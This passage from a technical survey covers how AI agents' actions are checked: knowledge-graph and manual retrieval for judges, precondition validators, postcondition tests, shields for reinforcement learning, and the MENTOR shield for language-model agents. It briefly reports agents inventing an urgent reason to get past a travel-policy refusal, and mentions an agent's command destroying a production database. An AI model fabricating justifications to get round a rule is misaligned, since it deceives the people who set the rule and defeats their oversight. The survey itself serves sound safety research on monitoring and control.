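Most of the missed errors that Orzechowski and colleagues examined came from queries that followed the wrong links or applied the wrong filter. In one of their invented examples, an agent that has to find out who founded Dublin looks up who was born there. The query agrees with the ontology because people are born in places and Dublin is a place. A check that looks only at types would likewise pass an order to delete a production database instead of a test copy, because both are databases.

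In robotics, *Hierarchical Planning for Complex Tasks with Knowledge Graph-RAG and Symbolic Verification* (Petruzzellis, Cornelio and Lio, 2025) connects a curated graph more closely to actions. Its simulated robot works on 12 kitchen tasks, from serving wine to preparing a plate of food in 41 steps. An ontology describes the kinds of objects, for example that an apple can be sliced, and the graph records each object's current state. A language model plans the task with the relevant part of the graph in its prompt. A program then runs through the plan using hand-written conditions and effects for each action, and reports the step at which a condition fails so that the model can correct the plan.

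Petruzzellis and colleagues scored each plan by how much of a correct plan it reproduced before its first error. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the full system scored 94.2 per cent. It scored 49.0 per cent without the program that checks the plan, and 85.3 per cent when the prompt contained the whole graph instead of the relevant part. With the small model Phi-3, the corresponding scores were 59.7, 54.3 and 18.6 per cent. The stronger model thus gained most from having its plan checked, and the weaker one from being given only the relevant part of the graph. The corrections also made plans longer, and the full system's plans with Gemini were on average more than twice as long as necessary.

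The same program can also monitor the robot as it works. After each action, it compares the expected state with what the robot's camera shows and treats a mismatch as a failure. This tests the forecast directly against the world, but only after the action has taken effect. The main results also measure plan quality, not the share of wrong forecasts that the comparison detects.

### Retrieving manuals for a judge

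Much of what people know about software exists only as text. A retrieval system splits manuals into short passages and finds those that match a query. A language model acting as a judge can then use the passages to compare the actions an agent is considering.

*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The system draws on more than 30,000 passages from the advice site WikiHow and from official guides to programs and websites. At the start of a task, a language model rewrites the user's request as a clearer query. The system compares numerical representations of the query and the passages to find the closest matches, which the model then ranks by relevance. At each step, the agent proposes several actions. The model reads the passages, predicts the next few states after each action, and ranks the actions by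 how promising they are.

Mei and colleagues tested this on tasks from OSWorld, a set of everyday jobs in desktop programs, using only tasks for which they had found tutorials. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 28.5 per cent of the tasks by itself, 27.8 per cent with the passages in its prompt, 31.2 per cent with imagined futures but no passages, and 38.5 per cent with R-WoM.

They also asked models to write out plans for 40 tasks. A judge found that 65 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's plans agreed with a tutorial when the model planned without passages, and 95 per cent when it had them. This second result is weaker than it looks because the judge compared the plans with tutorial passages from the same collection, so the model had often already read the text the judge would use to grade it.

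R-WoM combines passages, imagined futures and a judge. Its tests did not include a judge that had only the passages, so they cannot show whether the imagined futures were needed.

### Tutorials compared with true futures

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, ran the missing comparison on 360 OSWorld tasks, each with its own tutorial. The agent proposed three actions at each step, and a judge built on the same model picked one. In some versions the judge also received a model's descriptions of what it predicted would happen, as in R-WoM. In others it received the real result, which Nguyen and colleagues obtained by saving the state of the virtual machine, carrying out each proposed action, taking a screenshot and restoring the machine. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed within 50 steps.

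| Set-up | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone, no tutorial | 34.5 | 44.9 | 65.7 |
| Agent and judge, no tutorial | 32.5 | 47.4 | 65.1 |
| Only the judge reads the tutorial | 39.5 | 47.9 | 67.1 |
| Only the agent reads the tutorial | 45.7 | 55.4 | 70.9 |
| Both read the tutorial | 46.8 | 57.4 | 71.0 |
| Both read it, and the judge sees a predicted future, one step ahead | 40.2 | 54.0 | 71.7 |
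| Both read it, and the judge sees the true future, three steps ahead | 47.5 | 58.0 | 72.3 |

Giving the tutorial to both agent and judge raised success by 14.3, 10.0 and 5.9 percentage points for the three models. Adding predicted futures then lowered success for two of them. Even the true future screenshots added at most 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Without a tutorial, they helped somewhat, and looking two steps ahead raised Qwen3-VL-32B's success from 47.4 to 50.6 per cent.

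In Chen and Chen's household game, by contrast, true observations improved the choice of action by 8 to 11 points. The game reported in words that an impossible action had done nothing. On a desktop, the judge has to work out from a screenshot whether an action has helped, and if it can't, an accurate forecast is no use to it. Nguyen and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sort 2,116 failed runs by cause. The most common cause was that the agent and the judge wrongly took the task to be finished. The second was failure to see what a future screenshot meant for progress, as when the judge kept choosing an action that had already failed.

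Tutorials helped more on 169 tasks in scientific software, which the models probably knew less well. With a judge, Qwen3.8-27B's success rose from 30.4 to 48.3 per cent. Adding true futures three steps ahead brought it to 49.9 per cent, again not a significant gain.

Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 69 per cent of the tutorials for the 360 everyday tasks, and nobody checked them. It received each task's instruction and opening screenshot, searched the web and wrote a tutorial for that task. People verified the tutorials for the other 110 tasks by following the steps themselves. Nguyen and colleagues also tested Gemini's tutorials on those 110 tasks and found no significant difference. With Qwen3-VL-32B, the success rate was 75.0 per cent using Gemini's tutorials and 74.5 per cent using the verified ones.

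The unchecked guides were therefore good enough for these common programs. But a guide that names the files and menus in front of the agent is closer to a worked solution than to a manual, so some of the gain may come from Gemini doing part of the task for a smaller model.

### Better performance without more detection

These success rates don't show how many wrong forecasts the judge caught. A tutorial can also raise success by leading the agent to propose better actions, and the table suggests that this had a larger effect than improving the judge's checks. Giving the tutorial only to the judge, the arrangement closest to an outside check, raised success by 7.0, 0.5 and 2.0 points compared with a judge and no tutorial. Giving it only to the agent raised success by 13.2, 8.0 and 5.8 points. Once the agent had read it, letting the judge read it too added between 0.1 and 2.0 points.

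Orzechowski and colleagues found something similar with ontologies. The share of wrong answers caught by their check based on the curated ontology was 14.3 percentage points lower when the agent had that ontology in its prompt than when it had one derived from the data. An agent that has read the store makes fewer of the mistakes that the store can reveal. This is usually better than catching the mistakes afterward, but it makes checking against the same text a poor safeguard against the errors that remain.

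Choosing among actions also differs from checking them. The judges in both studies rank the agent's proposals, and the top one goes ahead even if every proposal would damage the machine. Measuring how well a judge detects bad actions would require giving it actions with known effects, one at a time, and counting the bad ones it passes and the good ones it blocks. Neither R-WoM's tests nor those of Nguyen and colleagues did this.

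### How retrieval goes wrong

The system may fetch the wrong passage. In an example from Mei and colleagues, a user asks for employees' ages to be calculated from their birthdays, and the system returns instructions for entering and formatting dates in a spreadsheet, which share words with the request but don't explain the calculation. Such failures were uncommon in their tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, there were 4 on OSWorld and 16 on WebArena, a set of website tasks, and the agent still completed 14 of these 20 tasks.

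An irrelevant passage may do little harm to an agent that can manage without it, but it is a more serious problem for a check, because the judge then relies on its own model instead of outside knowledge about the action.

R-WoM also searches only once, using the user's request. That suits a search for instructions, but instructions often leave out an action's side effects. For the Python agent, a search based on "set up this project" would probably return installation guides. The warning that Linux's own software relies on the same Python is in a document about package management. To find it, the system would have to search again when the agent proposes its command, this time for anything that depends on what the command will change.

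A passage can be relevant but out of date. Mei and colleagues' collection includes the manual for version 3.0 of the image editor GIMP, a guide to Ubuntu 22.04 and the latest help pages for LibreOffice. On a machine with other versions, a menu may have moved or an option may be missing. Older Python guides include commands that use pip to install packages straight into the system's Python, which many Linux systems now block. A judge that relied on such a guide would approve the command. Neither study measured how often this happens. Nguyen and colleagues largely avoided the problem, because people had tried out some of their tutorials and Gemini had written the others with the current screen in view.

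Even the right passage can be incomplete. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 40 tasks that the agent failed when the judge had only a tutorial but completed when the judge also saw screenshots of what the actions would actually lead to. The tutorials were partly correct but left out steps. The screenshots helped where an action had an obvious effect, such as creating a file, or where the agent had too few steps left to try the tutorial's alternatives.

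Finally, a model can misread a correct passage, such as by overlooking a condition. This is easier to catch when the knowledge is structured. In one of OntoAct's factory tasks, the model proposed to replace a storage unit and cited a suitable rule, but left out the rule's requirement that no material be arriving. The program compared the proposal with the rule, found the requirement missing and rejected the explanation. The agent opened the storage to look inside, added the missing condition to its next proposal and fixed the fault on its second turn. If the rule had been a sentence in a manual, no program could have compared it directly with the proposal, and a judge reading the manual might have overlooked the same condition.

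## Checking actions against rules for preconditions and effects

OntoAct's program could detect a missing condition because each rule listed its conditions separately. Researchers in automated planning have written actions this way since STRIPS, a planning program published in 1971 that controlled an early robot called Shakey. A STRIPS-style action consists of three lists: its preconditions, the facts it adds and the facts it removes.

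STRIPS makes the closed-world assumption, so the present state is simply the set of facts that are true. An action a is possible in state s if s contains all of its preconditions. The state after it is

s′ = (s − removed(a)) ∪ added(a).

A plan validator applies this formula to each action in turn. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) describes a typical validator, which checks that every line of the plan is a well-formed action, that each action's preconditions hold in the state the earlier actions produced, and that the goal holds at the end.

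### A mug and a closed cupboard

Suppose a household robot has to put a mug away, and its plan is to find the mug, pick it up and put it in the cupboard, which is closed. Leaving out the robot's movements, the validator works through the plan like this:

| Step | Preconditions | Adds | Removes | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | hand empty |
| Find the mug | none | mug found | nothing | hand empty, mug found |
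| Pick up the mug | mug found, hand empty | holding mug | hand empty | mug found, holding mug |
| Put the mug in the cupboard | holding mug, cupboard open | mug in cupboard, hand empty | holding mug | none: the validator refuses the step |

The last step fails because its rule requires "cupboard open" and the state does not contain that fact. The robot has not moved yet, so the planner can still insert "open the cupboard" before the last step. If the rules require an empty hand for opening doors, the inserted step fails too, and the robot has to open the cupboard before it picks up the mug. The validator can detect this second failure only because it updates the state after every step.

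STRIPS also assumes that an action changes only what its lists mention. This keeps the rules short, but it can make the check repeat the agent's mistake. A rule for changing a machine's Python version might require administrator rights and an installed copy of the new version, and list the python3 link as the only thing that changes. The validator would then keep "package manager works" as true, just as the agent did. Even if the package manager were required to keep working, the validator would not reject the plan unless the rule also listed the damage to the package manager as an effect.

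### What the rules caught in a simulated household

*SAGE*, published in September 2026, places a check of this kind between a language model and a simulated household robot. Its rules are about 250 lines of Python that track where the robot is, what it has found, what it is holding, and what is open or switched on. At the first violation, the program returns a specific reason, such as picking something up before finding it. The planner then rewrites the rest of that part of the task and keeps the completed steps. The check never calls a language model, and it took 0.008 milliseconds per plan on a small computer of the kind that robots carry.

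On 38 tasks with four models, the check blocked 206 actions whose preconditions did not hold. The share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points for a planner that writes its whole plan at once. The rules do not use the simulator's results, so this increase is independent evidence that they work. The gain was 8.1 points for a planner that reasons before answering, 4.1 for one that divides the task into sub-goals, and 1.6 for the system's own planner, which already checks its plans. None of these three smaller gains was statistically significant.

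A step could satisfy the rules and still fail. In a related test with five models, about 96 per cent of the full system's steps satisfied the rules, but the simulator accepted only 71 per cent. The most common remaining problem was that plans referred to objects ambiguously or to objects that were not there. In the mug example, "find the mug" adds the fact "mug found" even if there is no mug in the room.

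*SAGE* also reports results on the Embodied Agent Interface, an independent benchmark with its own model of what actions do. With the check, the share of executable plans rose by 3.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 3.6 points for one with 7 billion, but fell by 1.5 points for one with 14 billion. The share of tasks done correctly did not change for any of them.

The larger model probably made fewer of the mistakes that the rules can catch. Correctness did not improve, because these rules, like WALL-E's, test only whether an action is possible. They can help a robot deal with a closed cupboard, but they won't stop it from putting away the wrong mug. They also check only the next action's preconditions, whereas shields use rules about long-run safety to block actions that lead to unsafe states.

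A full validator catches more of these errors because it also tests whether a plan reaches the goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) validated complete plans written by models. When Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite wrote plans without any special prompting, 45 per cent were executable but only 25 per cent reached the goal. A check of preconditions alone would have passed the 20 per cent that were executable but missed the goal. However, testing the goal requires someone to state it as a list of facts, and household instructions come as ordinary sentences.

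### Learning the rules from experience

Each new environment needs its own rules, but people may not have to write them all by hand. *SAGE* includes a program that learns preconditions from records of which actions succeeded in which states. For each verb, it looks for the facts that must all be true for the action to work. It recovered 14 of 16 rules in the original simulator and 13 of 16 in computer-generated houses, and it scored 0.89 on new data from the text game ALFWorld. The learned rules worked about as well as the hand-written ones, and deleting rules at random weakened the check only gradually. But records of success and failure show only which actions are possible, not whether a successful action did harm.

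Zhu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *PSALM-V*, built a system that also learns effects. A language model proposes a plan, the system carries it out, and the model suggests why any step failed. The system scores how credible each possible precondition and effect is, and lowers the score when later evidence contradicts it. A standard planner then uses the most credible rules to look for a plan that reaches the goal.

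Zhu and colleagues compared the learned rules with the true ones using the F1 score, which counts both missing and extra conditions as errors. The system scored 91 out of 100 in ALFRED, a simulated household, and 100 in two simple games. Its plans in ALFRED succeeded 74 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent when Claude 3.7 planned without rules. Rules that Claude 3.7 wrote in a single attempt scored 76, but none of the plans based on them worked.

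A check may tolerate gaps in its rules better than a planner does, since a missing precondition lets through only the bad actions it would have blocked. A false precondition can do much more damage, as NeSyC's idle agent showed. Learning rules by trial and error means letting some actions fail, which is fine in a game but not on a production server.

### Do capable models still need a validator?

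Checking a plan is more useful if the model can try again after a rejection. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed that language models suggest plans and outside critics judge them. Hard critics test whether a plan is correct, for example whether its preconditions hold and its resources suffice. VAL, which validates plans in PDDL, the standard language for rules of this kind, could serve as a hard critic. Soft critics judge matters such as style and may be language models. The critics' feedback can be "try again", a list of errors or a suggested correction, and the model keeps proposing plans until every hard critic accepts one.

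Any plan that leaves the loop is correct according to the hard critics' rules, but whether the loop produces one depends on the model's ability. At the time, only about 12 per cent of GPT-4's plans were valid on average. With feedback from VAL, success on the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld reached 82 per cent within 15 rounds. When meaningless names replaced the familiar ones, success reached only about 10 per cent, because the model seldom proposed anything close to a valid plan.

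Newer models have overturned another claim by Kambhampati and colleagues, that language models cannot plan by themselves. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains and tested models on them without tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner they tested solved 234 with up to 30 minutes per task. Some of the models' valid plans were more than 200 steps long. Gemini still solved 231 tasks when random strings replaced all the names. GPT-3.5 solved none, even with the ordinary names.

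Some models now gain little from outside help. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97 per cent of a set of planning problems by itself, and a pipeline built around PDDL changed that by 0.1 percentage points. The same pipeline raised GPT-5-mini's average from 76.6 to 91.6 per cent.

The stronger argument for a validator is that it can guarantee that a plan is correct under the rules. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of Blocksworld puzzles with three to five blocks, but only about 24 per cent of larger ones that needed at least 20 steps. When an outside verifier checked its plans in a loop, it solved 98.2 per cent of the larger ones. The model also wrote full plans for 54 per cent of puzzles that had no solution. Valmeekam and colleagues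 argued that high accuracy is not enough for safety-critical work if the model presents its wrong plans as confidently as its right ones.

That argument still holds for much better models. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 115 of the 360 tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL because a language model's plans are not guaranteed to be valid. A validator becomes less important for solving the task as models improve, but it checks a plan in a fraction of a second, so it is worth having wherever someone has already written the rules.

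Researchers have also begun to move verification to an earlier stage. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) recommends using language models to write planning programs, which people can verify once and then run without the model. In a talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026), Seipp similarly argued that using a language model as the planner is still rarely the best choice, even though the latest models beat the strongest conventional planners in several domains.

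The guarantee is possible because all these puzzles come with complete rules. A typical Linux machine has no such description of everything a command might change.

### Agents that know the rules and break them

An agent that acts one step at a time may make more mistakes than a model that writes a complete plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested the same four models in both roles. The best set-up solved 78 per cent of solvable tasks by writing a plan, but only 40 per cent by acting. The agents could read a list of every action's requirements and look at the current state at any time, but they looked before only 7.3 per cent of their actions. An impossible action ended the run, and 84 per cent of the failed runs ended this way.

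A critic that used the agent's own model and was given the same history barely reduced the share of runs ended by impossible actions, from 67 per cent to 66 per cent. It also rejected so many proposals that 15 per cent of runs ran out of steps, compared with 0.6 per cent without it.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend running a validator before every action, which would have applied the rules for these agents. They did not test whether the agents would recover after the validator refused an action. Their models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and smaller versions of each, none trained for long reasoning, so current agents may break far fewer rules.

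### Checking what actually happened

A validator works with a calculated state, which can differ from the real one. In the mug example, the calculated state contains "holding mug" because the rule for picking up adds it, even if the mug slips out of the gripper. Zhu and colleagues saw this problem with a real robot arm. Their system correctly learned every rule for stacking blocks, but the arm sometimes failed to carry out a movement, and the robot met only two thirds of its goal conditions.

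A postcondition test checks the real state after an action. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built such tests for agents that call outside services. Suppose an agent asks a server to record an invoice and the connection times out. The server may have done nothing, recorded the full invoice or saved a row without the amount. The error message is the same in each case, so an agent that retries without checking may record the invoice twice.

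The test reads the record and returns true, false or unknown. It returns true only if the row exists and has the right invoice number and amount. If it checked only that the row exists, a half-finished row would pass. It returns unknown when the reading is inconclusive, for instance because an update may not have reached the copy of the database that the test reads. The test changes nothing, so the agent can safely repeat it.

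After an ambiguous reply, the program waits and runs the test. If the result is true, the agent moves on. If it is unknown, the program waits and tests again. If it is false, the program repeats the action with an identifying label, which lets a server that supports such labels ignore a duplicate request.

Mansoor and colleagues tried this on two simulated tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice, with 25 runs per setting. When faults were most frequent, agents that retried without testing duplicated an action in 72 per cent of the customer runs and 76 per cent of the invoice runs. Agents that used the test duplicated an action in 20 per cent of runs on each task. Success on the customer task rose from 64 to 100 per cent, while success on the invoice task had little room to improve.

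Most of the benefit came from testing rather than retrying. In a separate comparison on the customer task, agents that retried without testing succeeded about 58 per cent of the time, agents that tested without retrying about 80 per cent, and agents that did both about 72 per cent. The last two figures are too close to rank on so few runs. Retrying is risky, though, because a test that reads an out-of-date copy can return false for an action that worked, and the program then repeats the action.

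In Mansoor and colleagues' procedure, the test runs only after an ambiguous reply. The program accepts a report of success without checking it, so it would miss silent failures. Testing after every action would catch more of them but would require an extra reading each time.

Because such a test does not depend on the rules' predictions, it can catch errors that the rules missed. It can show that an action had only part of its intended effect, or that another program has changed the same record in the meantime. It can also keep the next action from going wrong, as a test for the missing folder would have done in the Gemini CLI case.

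Checking after an action works well for damage that the agent can undo, but someone still has to decide what to test. If the list of tests includes "the package manager starts", a test run after the Python agent's change fails within seconds, and the agent can point python3 back at the old version.

A test that runs after an action is too late to prevent irreversible damage. A test run after Grigorev's destroy command would have correctly shown that the production database was gone. A test can detect that a customer has received two welcome messages, but nobody can unsend the second one. Deletions without a backup, payments and messages need a check before the action, even if that check relies on an imperfect prediction.

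## Shields that block actions leading to unsafe states

A shield uses a model of the environment to work out which actions leave the agent a way to stay safe afterwards, and it blocks the others. This is useful because an action can meet all its preconditions and do exactly what the agent expected, yet leave the agent with no way to avoid damage. For example, a delivery drone might fly into a gap between two buildings, where the next gust pushes it into a wall whatever it does.

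The model is usually a Markov decision process (MDP). It lists the possible states, the actions available in each state and, for each action, the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier events. For a drone flying over a grid, the states are the cells it can occupy, the actions are moves in the four compass directions, and the probabilities reflect how often the wind pushes it off course.

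A shield also needs a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens, such as "the drone never hits a building". The designer marks every state that violates the property as unsafe. The shield computes its own forecast from the model and compares it with the property, so the agent does not have to state one. An agent that satisfies the property may still be useless, as a drone that never takes off would be.

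### Before or after the agent's choice

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017, presented at the AAAI conference in 2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed shields for agents that learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward. A penalty for crashing teaches such an agent to avoid crashes only after it has crashed, whereas a shield can prevent crashes from its first attempt onward.

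A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or check the choice afterwards and replace it if it is unsafe. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) compare the two arrangements in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The list leaves the final choice to the agent, but it works easily only with learning methods that can exclude forbidden actions. Replacement works with almost any agent, but it can confuse learning. Suppose the agent chooses north, but the shield substitutes west and the drone earns a reward. The agent may then credit the reward to north, so the training program should attach it to the action the drone took.

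### Working backwards from a crash

A program computes the shield by working backwards from the unsafe states. It marks those states, then marks every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment could produce a marked state next. It repeats this second step until there are no new states to mark. The unmarked states form the safe region, and the shield allows an action only if every possible outcome lies inside that region.

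Koenighofer and colleagues work through this on a grid with numbered columns and lettered rows. Cells 5A and 5B are buildings, and a southwesterly wind can push the drone to the northeast. Their model gives these outcomes for flying north or east from two nearby cells:

| Cell | Move | Outcome without a gust | Outcome with a gust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4A | East | 5A (building) | 5B (building) |
| 4A | North | 4B | 5B (building) |
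| 3A | East | 4A | 4B |
| 3A | North | 3B | 4B |

Suppose these are the drone's only moves. The first round marks 4A, because a gust can carry the drone into 5B whichever way it flies. It does not mark 3A, because neither move from there can hit a building. But if 4B is also marked, the next round adds 3A, because a gust can carry the drone from 3A to 4B on either move. In the full example, the marked cells extend up to three moves from a crash.

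From every cell in the safe region, at least one action keeps the drone in the region, whatever the wind does. A drone that starts there can therefore stay there indefinitely. The shield only has to check one move at a time, because the map already accounts for later moves.

The computation takes time proportional to the size of the model, which can be enormous. Designers shrink the model by leaving out details that don't affect safety, such as the temperature or the parcel's destination. According to Koenighofer and colleagues, shields can now handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

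This version treats the environment as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome, however unlikely. In one test, Koenighofer and colleagues added a second drone and modelled it as trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never collided during training and learned to deliver parcels in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed, because the shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions.

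### Allowing a small risk

A shield that guards against every possible outcome may block every action, for example when a sensor could fail at any moment, however rarely. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if the smallest achievable chance of reaching an unsafe state within h steps is at most a threshold, ε.

Let xₕ(s) be that smallest chance, starting from state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe. For any other state, x₀(s) is 0, since no steps remain in which anything could go wrong, and for larger h

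xₕ(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · xₕ₋₁(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The sum is the risk of one action, on the assumption that the agent acts as safely as it can afterwards. The minimum picks the least risky action. The shield compares each action's sum with ε.

Suppose a gust displaces the drone 5 per cent of the time. From cell 4A, flying east has a risk of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 1, a certain crash. Flying north has a risk of 0.05 + 0.95 · xₕ₋₁(4B). A threshold of 0.03 blocks both moves. A threshold of 0.05 allows north only if the remaining risk from 4B is zero. If the shield blocks every action in a cell, the drone needs a fallback, such as landing or taking the least risky action.

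The limit h on the number of steps matters because anything with a fixed chance of happening at each step will almost certainly happen eventually. Without the limit, the probabilistic shield would be nearly as strict as the absolute one. A designer might set h to the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

Koenighofer and colleagues tried this on another grid, where the wind's direction varied from cell to cell and had a 5 per cent chance of displacing the drone. They looked 20 steps ahead and used thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Without a shield, the agent learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings, with a fairly high risk of a crash. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew through the gap but kept slightly further from the buildings. With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way round them and earned less reward.

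Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. The agents allowed some risk also learned faster and collected more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent allowed no risk. In this small example, the shield's model matched the simulated wind exactly, so the results illustrate the trade-off but are a less reliable guide to how a real drone would perform.

### Small risks that add up

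Koenighofer and colleagues themselves point out a flaw in the probabilistic rule. At every step, it checks whether the agent could still stay within the threshold from then on. It does not count risks the agent has already taken and survived, so an agent can take an acceptable risk again and again.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a run with three stages. At each of the first two, the agent can take a safe action or one that fails 10 per cent of the time. The last stage has an unavoidable 10 per cent chance of failure. The chance of failure over the whole run must not exceed 20 per cent.

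At the first stage, the risky action followed by safe behaviour gives a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the shield allows it. If the agent survives, the shield calculates 0.19 again at the second stage and allows the risky action again. But an agent that takes the risky action both times fails with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271, well over the limit.

Tracking past risks can improve a shield but cannot make it perfect. Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with at least one safe agent.

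In rough outline, the proof has a coin toss send the agent into one of two rooms. Each room has a harmless button and a button that certainly causes a disaster, and the probability of disaster must not exceed 50 per cent. An agent that would press the dangerous button in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, but an agent that would press it in both does not. The shield has information only about the room the agent has entered, not about what the agent would have done in the other. To keep the second kind of agent within the limit, the shield has to block the dangerous button in at least one room, and it then also interferes with an acceptable agent that would press the button only in that room.

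A shield must therefore be based on an assumption about what would have happened elsewhere. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which is based on the safest behaviour there. It never blocks an agent that respects the limit, but it can let the total risk exceed that limit. A pessimistic shield is based on the worst behaviour and enforces the limit, but in their tests it allowed only what an absolute shield would have allowed.

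Their better solution is to decide in advance where the agent may take risks. In the example with the rooms, the shield could allow the dangerous button on the left but never on the right. For a larger environment, a program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of an agent's past choices, adding them to the allowed actions one at a time. After each addition, it computes the risk of the worst agent that the shield would now allow, and removes the addition if that risk exceeds the limit. The program can also build the shield while the agent is working, but it must update the shield only between runs, because an update during a run can break the guarantee.

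The table shows one of their drone tasks, with a limit of 20 per cent and an agent that pursued its reward without regard for safety. The earlier probabilistic shield in this comparison blocks any single action that raises the risk by more than a set amount.

| Shield | Chance of reaching an unsafe state (%) | Share of choices allowed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 100 |
| Absolute | 0.0 | 20.7 |
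| Earlier probabilistic shield | 24.0 | about 100 |
| Built from a log | 20.0 | 65.6 |
| Built during operation | 16.0 | 53.8 |

The earlier shield had no effect here, while the absolute one blocked four choices in five. The new shields used most or all of the permitted risk without exceeding it. The earlier shield did better with an agent that acted at random on the same task under the same limit. It allowed 83.9 per cent of choices at a risk of only 5.2 per cent, while the new ones allowed about 72 per cent. A random agent seldom repeats itself, which may be why a log of its past choices helped so little.

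### What the guarantee assumes

These theorems are about the model, so they hold in the real world only as far as the model is accurate. If the model treats a dangerous state as harmless, the shield won't block actions that lead to it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that existing shields typically assume the safety-relevant dynamics are known, though designers seldom know them in practice, and builds shields from learned dynamics instead.

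The shield also needs accurate information about the current state. It can keep a drone out of every cell marked as a building, but it cannot detect when the camera has misclassified a building as open sky. When a sensor measures only part of the state, a designer can sometimes compute a more cautious shield that allows fewer actions.

A shield works only if its safety property covers the harm in question and a safe action is available. If no action is safe enough, the designer cannot compute a shield and has to accept a higher risk or choose a fallback.

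An agent working on an ordinary computer meets few of these conditions. A shield whose model left out the link between the system's Python and the package manager would approve the Python agent's command. A plan validator would approve it too, but the shield would also give a proof of safety based on the incomplete model.

### A shield built from a manual

Some researchers model the rules of the job instead of the computer. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield for language-model agents that follow written procedures. Its example is a company's manual for booking business trips. The agent must check the distance before booking anything, must not book a flight for a trip under 500 kilometres, and may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

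A language model translates the manual into formal rules once, before the agent starts work. Rules about order are written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "no booking until a distance check" or "a booking must eventually succeed". Rules about details, such as the class of travel, become constraints that a solver can test. A second model uses the same manual to generate sequences of actions and label each one as compliant or not. An ordinary program then compares these labels with the results from the formal rules. Where they differ, the translating model revises a rule or challenges the label, and a third model resolves any remaining disagreements. Agreement is evidence that the rules match the manual, but all three models could misinterpret a sentence in the same way.

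The rest of the construction resembles the drone's shield. A program turns the rules about order into a game in which the agent chooses an action and the environment determines the result. The program marks an action as unsafe if it could leave the agent with no compliant way to finish. It also marks actions that bring the agent closer to completing its duties. Safety properties alone can't ensure that the agent completes them, because an agent that books nothing breaks no prohibition. MENTOR blocks the agent's request to end the task while a duty remains open, at least until the agent reaches a preset number of actions.

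When the shield blocks an action, it quotes the relevant sentence of the manual and suggests an allowed alternative. If the agent asks for business class without an urgent reason, the solver proposes the same flight in economy. In Anand and colleagues' tests, unshielded agents that had been refused business class often invented an urgent reason and tried again. MENTOR accepts a reason only if the user's request included it.

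If a model's output probabilities are accessible, the shield can also act earlier, while the agent is writing out its action. It sets the probability of forbidden action names to zero and raises that of useful ones. This is close to the shield by Alshiekh and colleagues that gives the agent a list of safe actions. Blocking a finished action and replying with advice is closer to their shield that acts after the agent has chosen. The advice worked better for stronger models, which could act on it. Llama 3.1, a small and older model, often did better when the shield changed its probabilities.

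### What MENTOR's verdicts rest on

Once the rules exist, the verdicts are deterministic, so the same rules and recorded facts always give the same answer. But some of the facts come from a language model, which Anand and colleagues call the labeler. It reads the user's request and any tool results written as ordinary text, and turns them into entries such as "urgent: false" or "500 km or more". If it records an invented emergency as real, the wrong ticket will be approved even though the rules are applied correctly.

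Whether the shield works can depend on the labeler. In one set of tasks, an agent running on Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts on 80 per cent of tasks when GPT-4.1 was the labeler. The figure was between 2 and 7 per cent with any of five open models that had no special training for labeling, and 68 per cent with a small open model that Anand and colleagues trained on GPT-4.1's labels. The choice of labeler made little difference on a set of retail tasks.

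Even when a shield's verdicts are perfectly repeatable, they can depend heavily on which model wrote the rules. The same agent succeeded in all three attempts on 64 per cent of office tasks with rules written by Claude Opus 5, and on 34 per cent with rules written by Claude Sonnet.

The main results count a task as passed only if the agent followed the manual and finished the job in all five attempts. The table gives the percentage of tasks that two commercial models passed on MANTRA, a benchmark from the same researchers.

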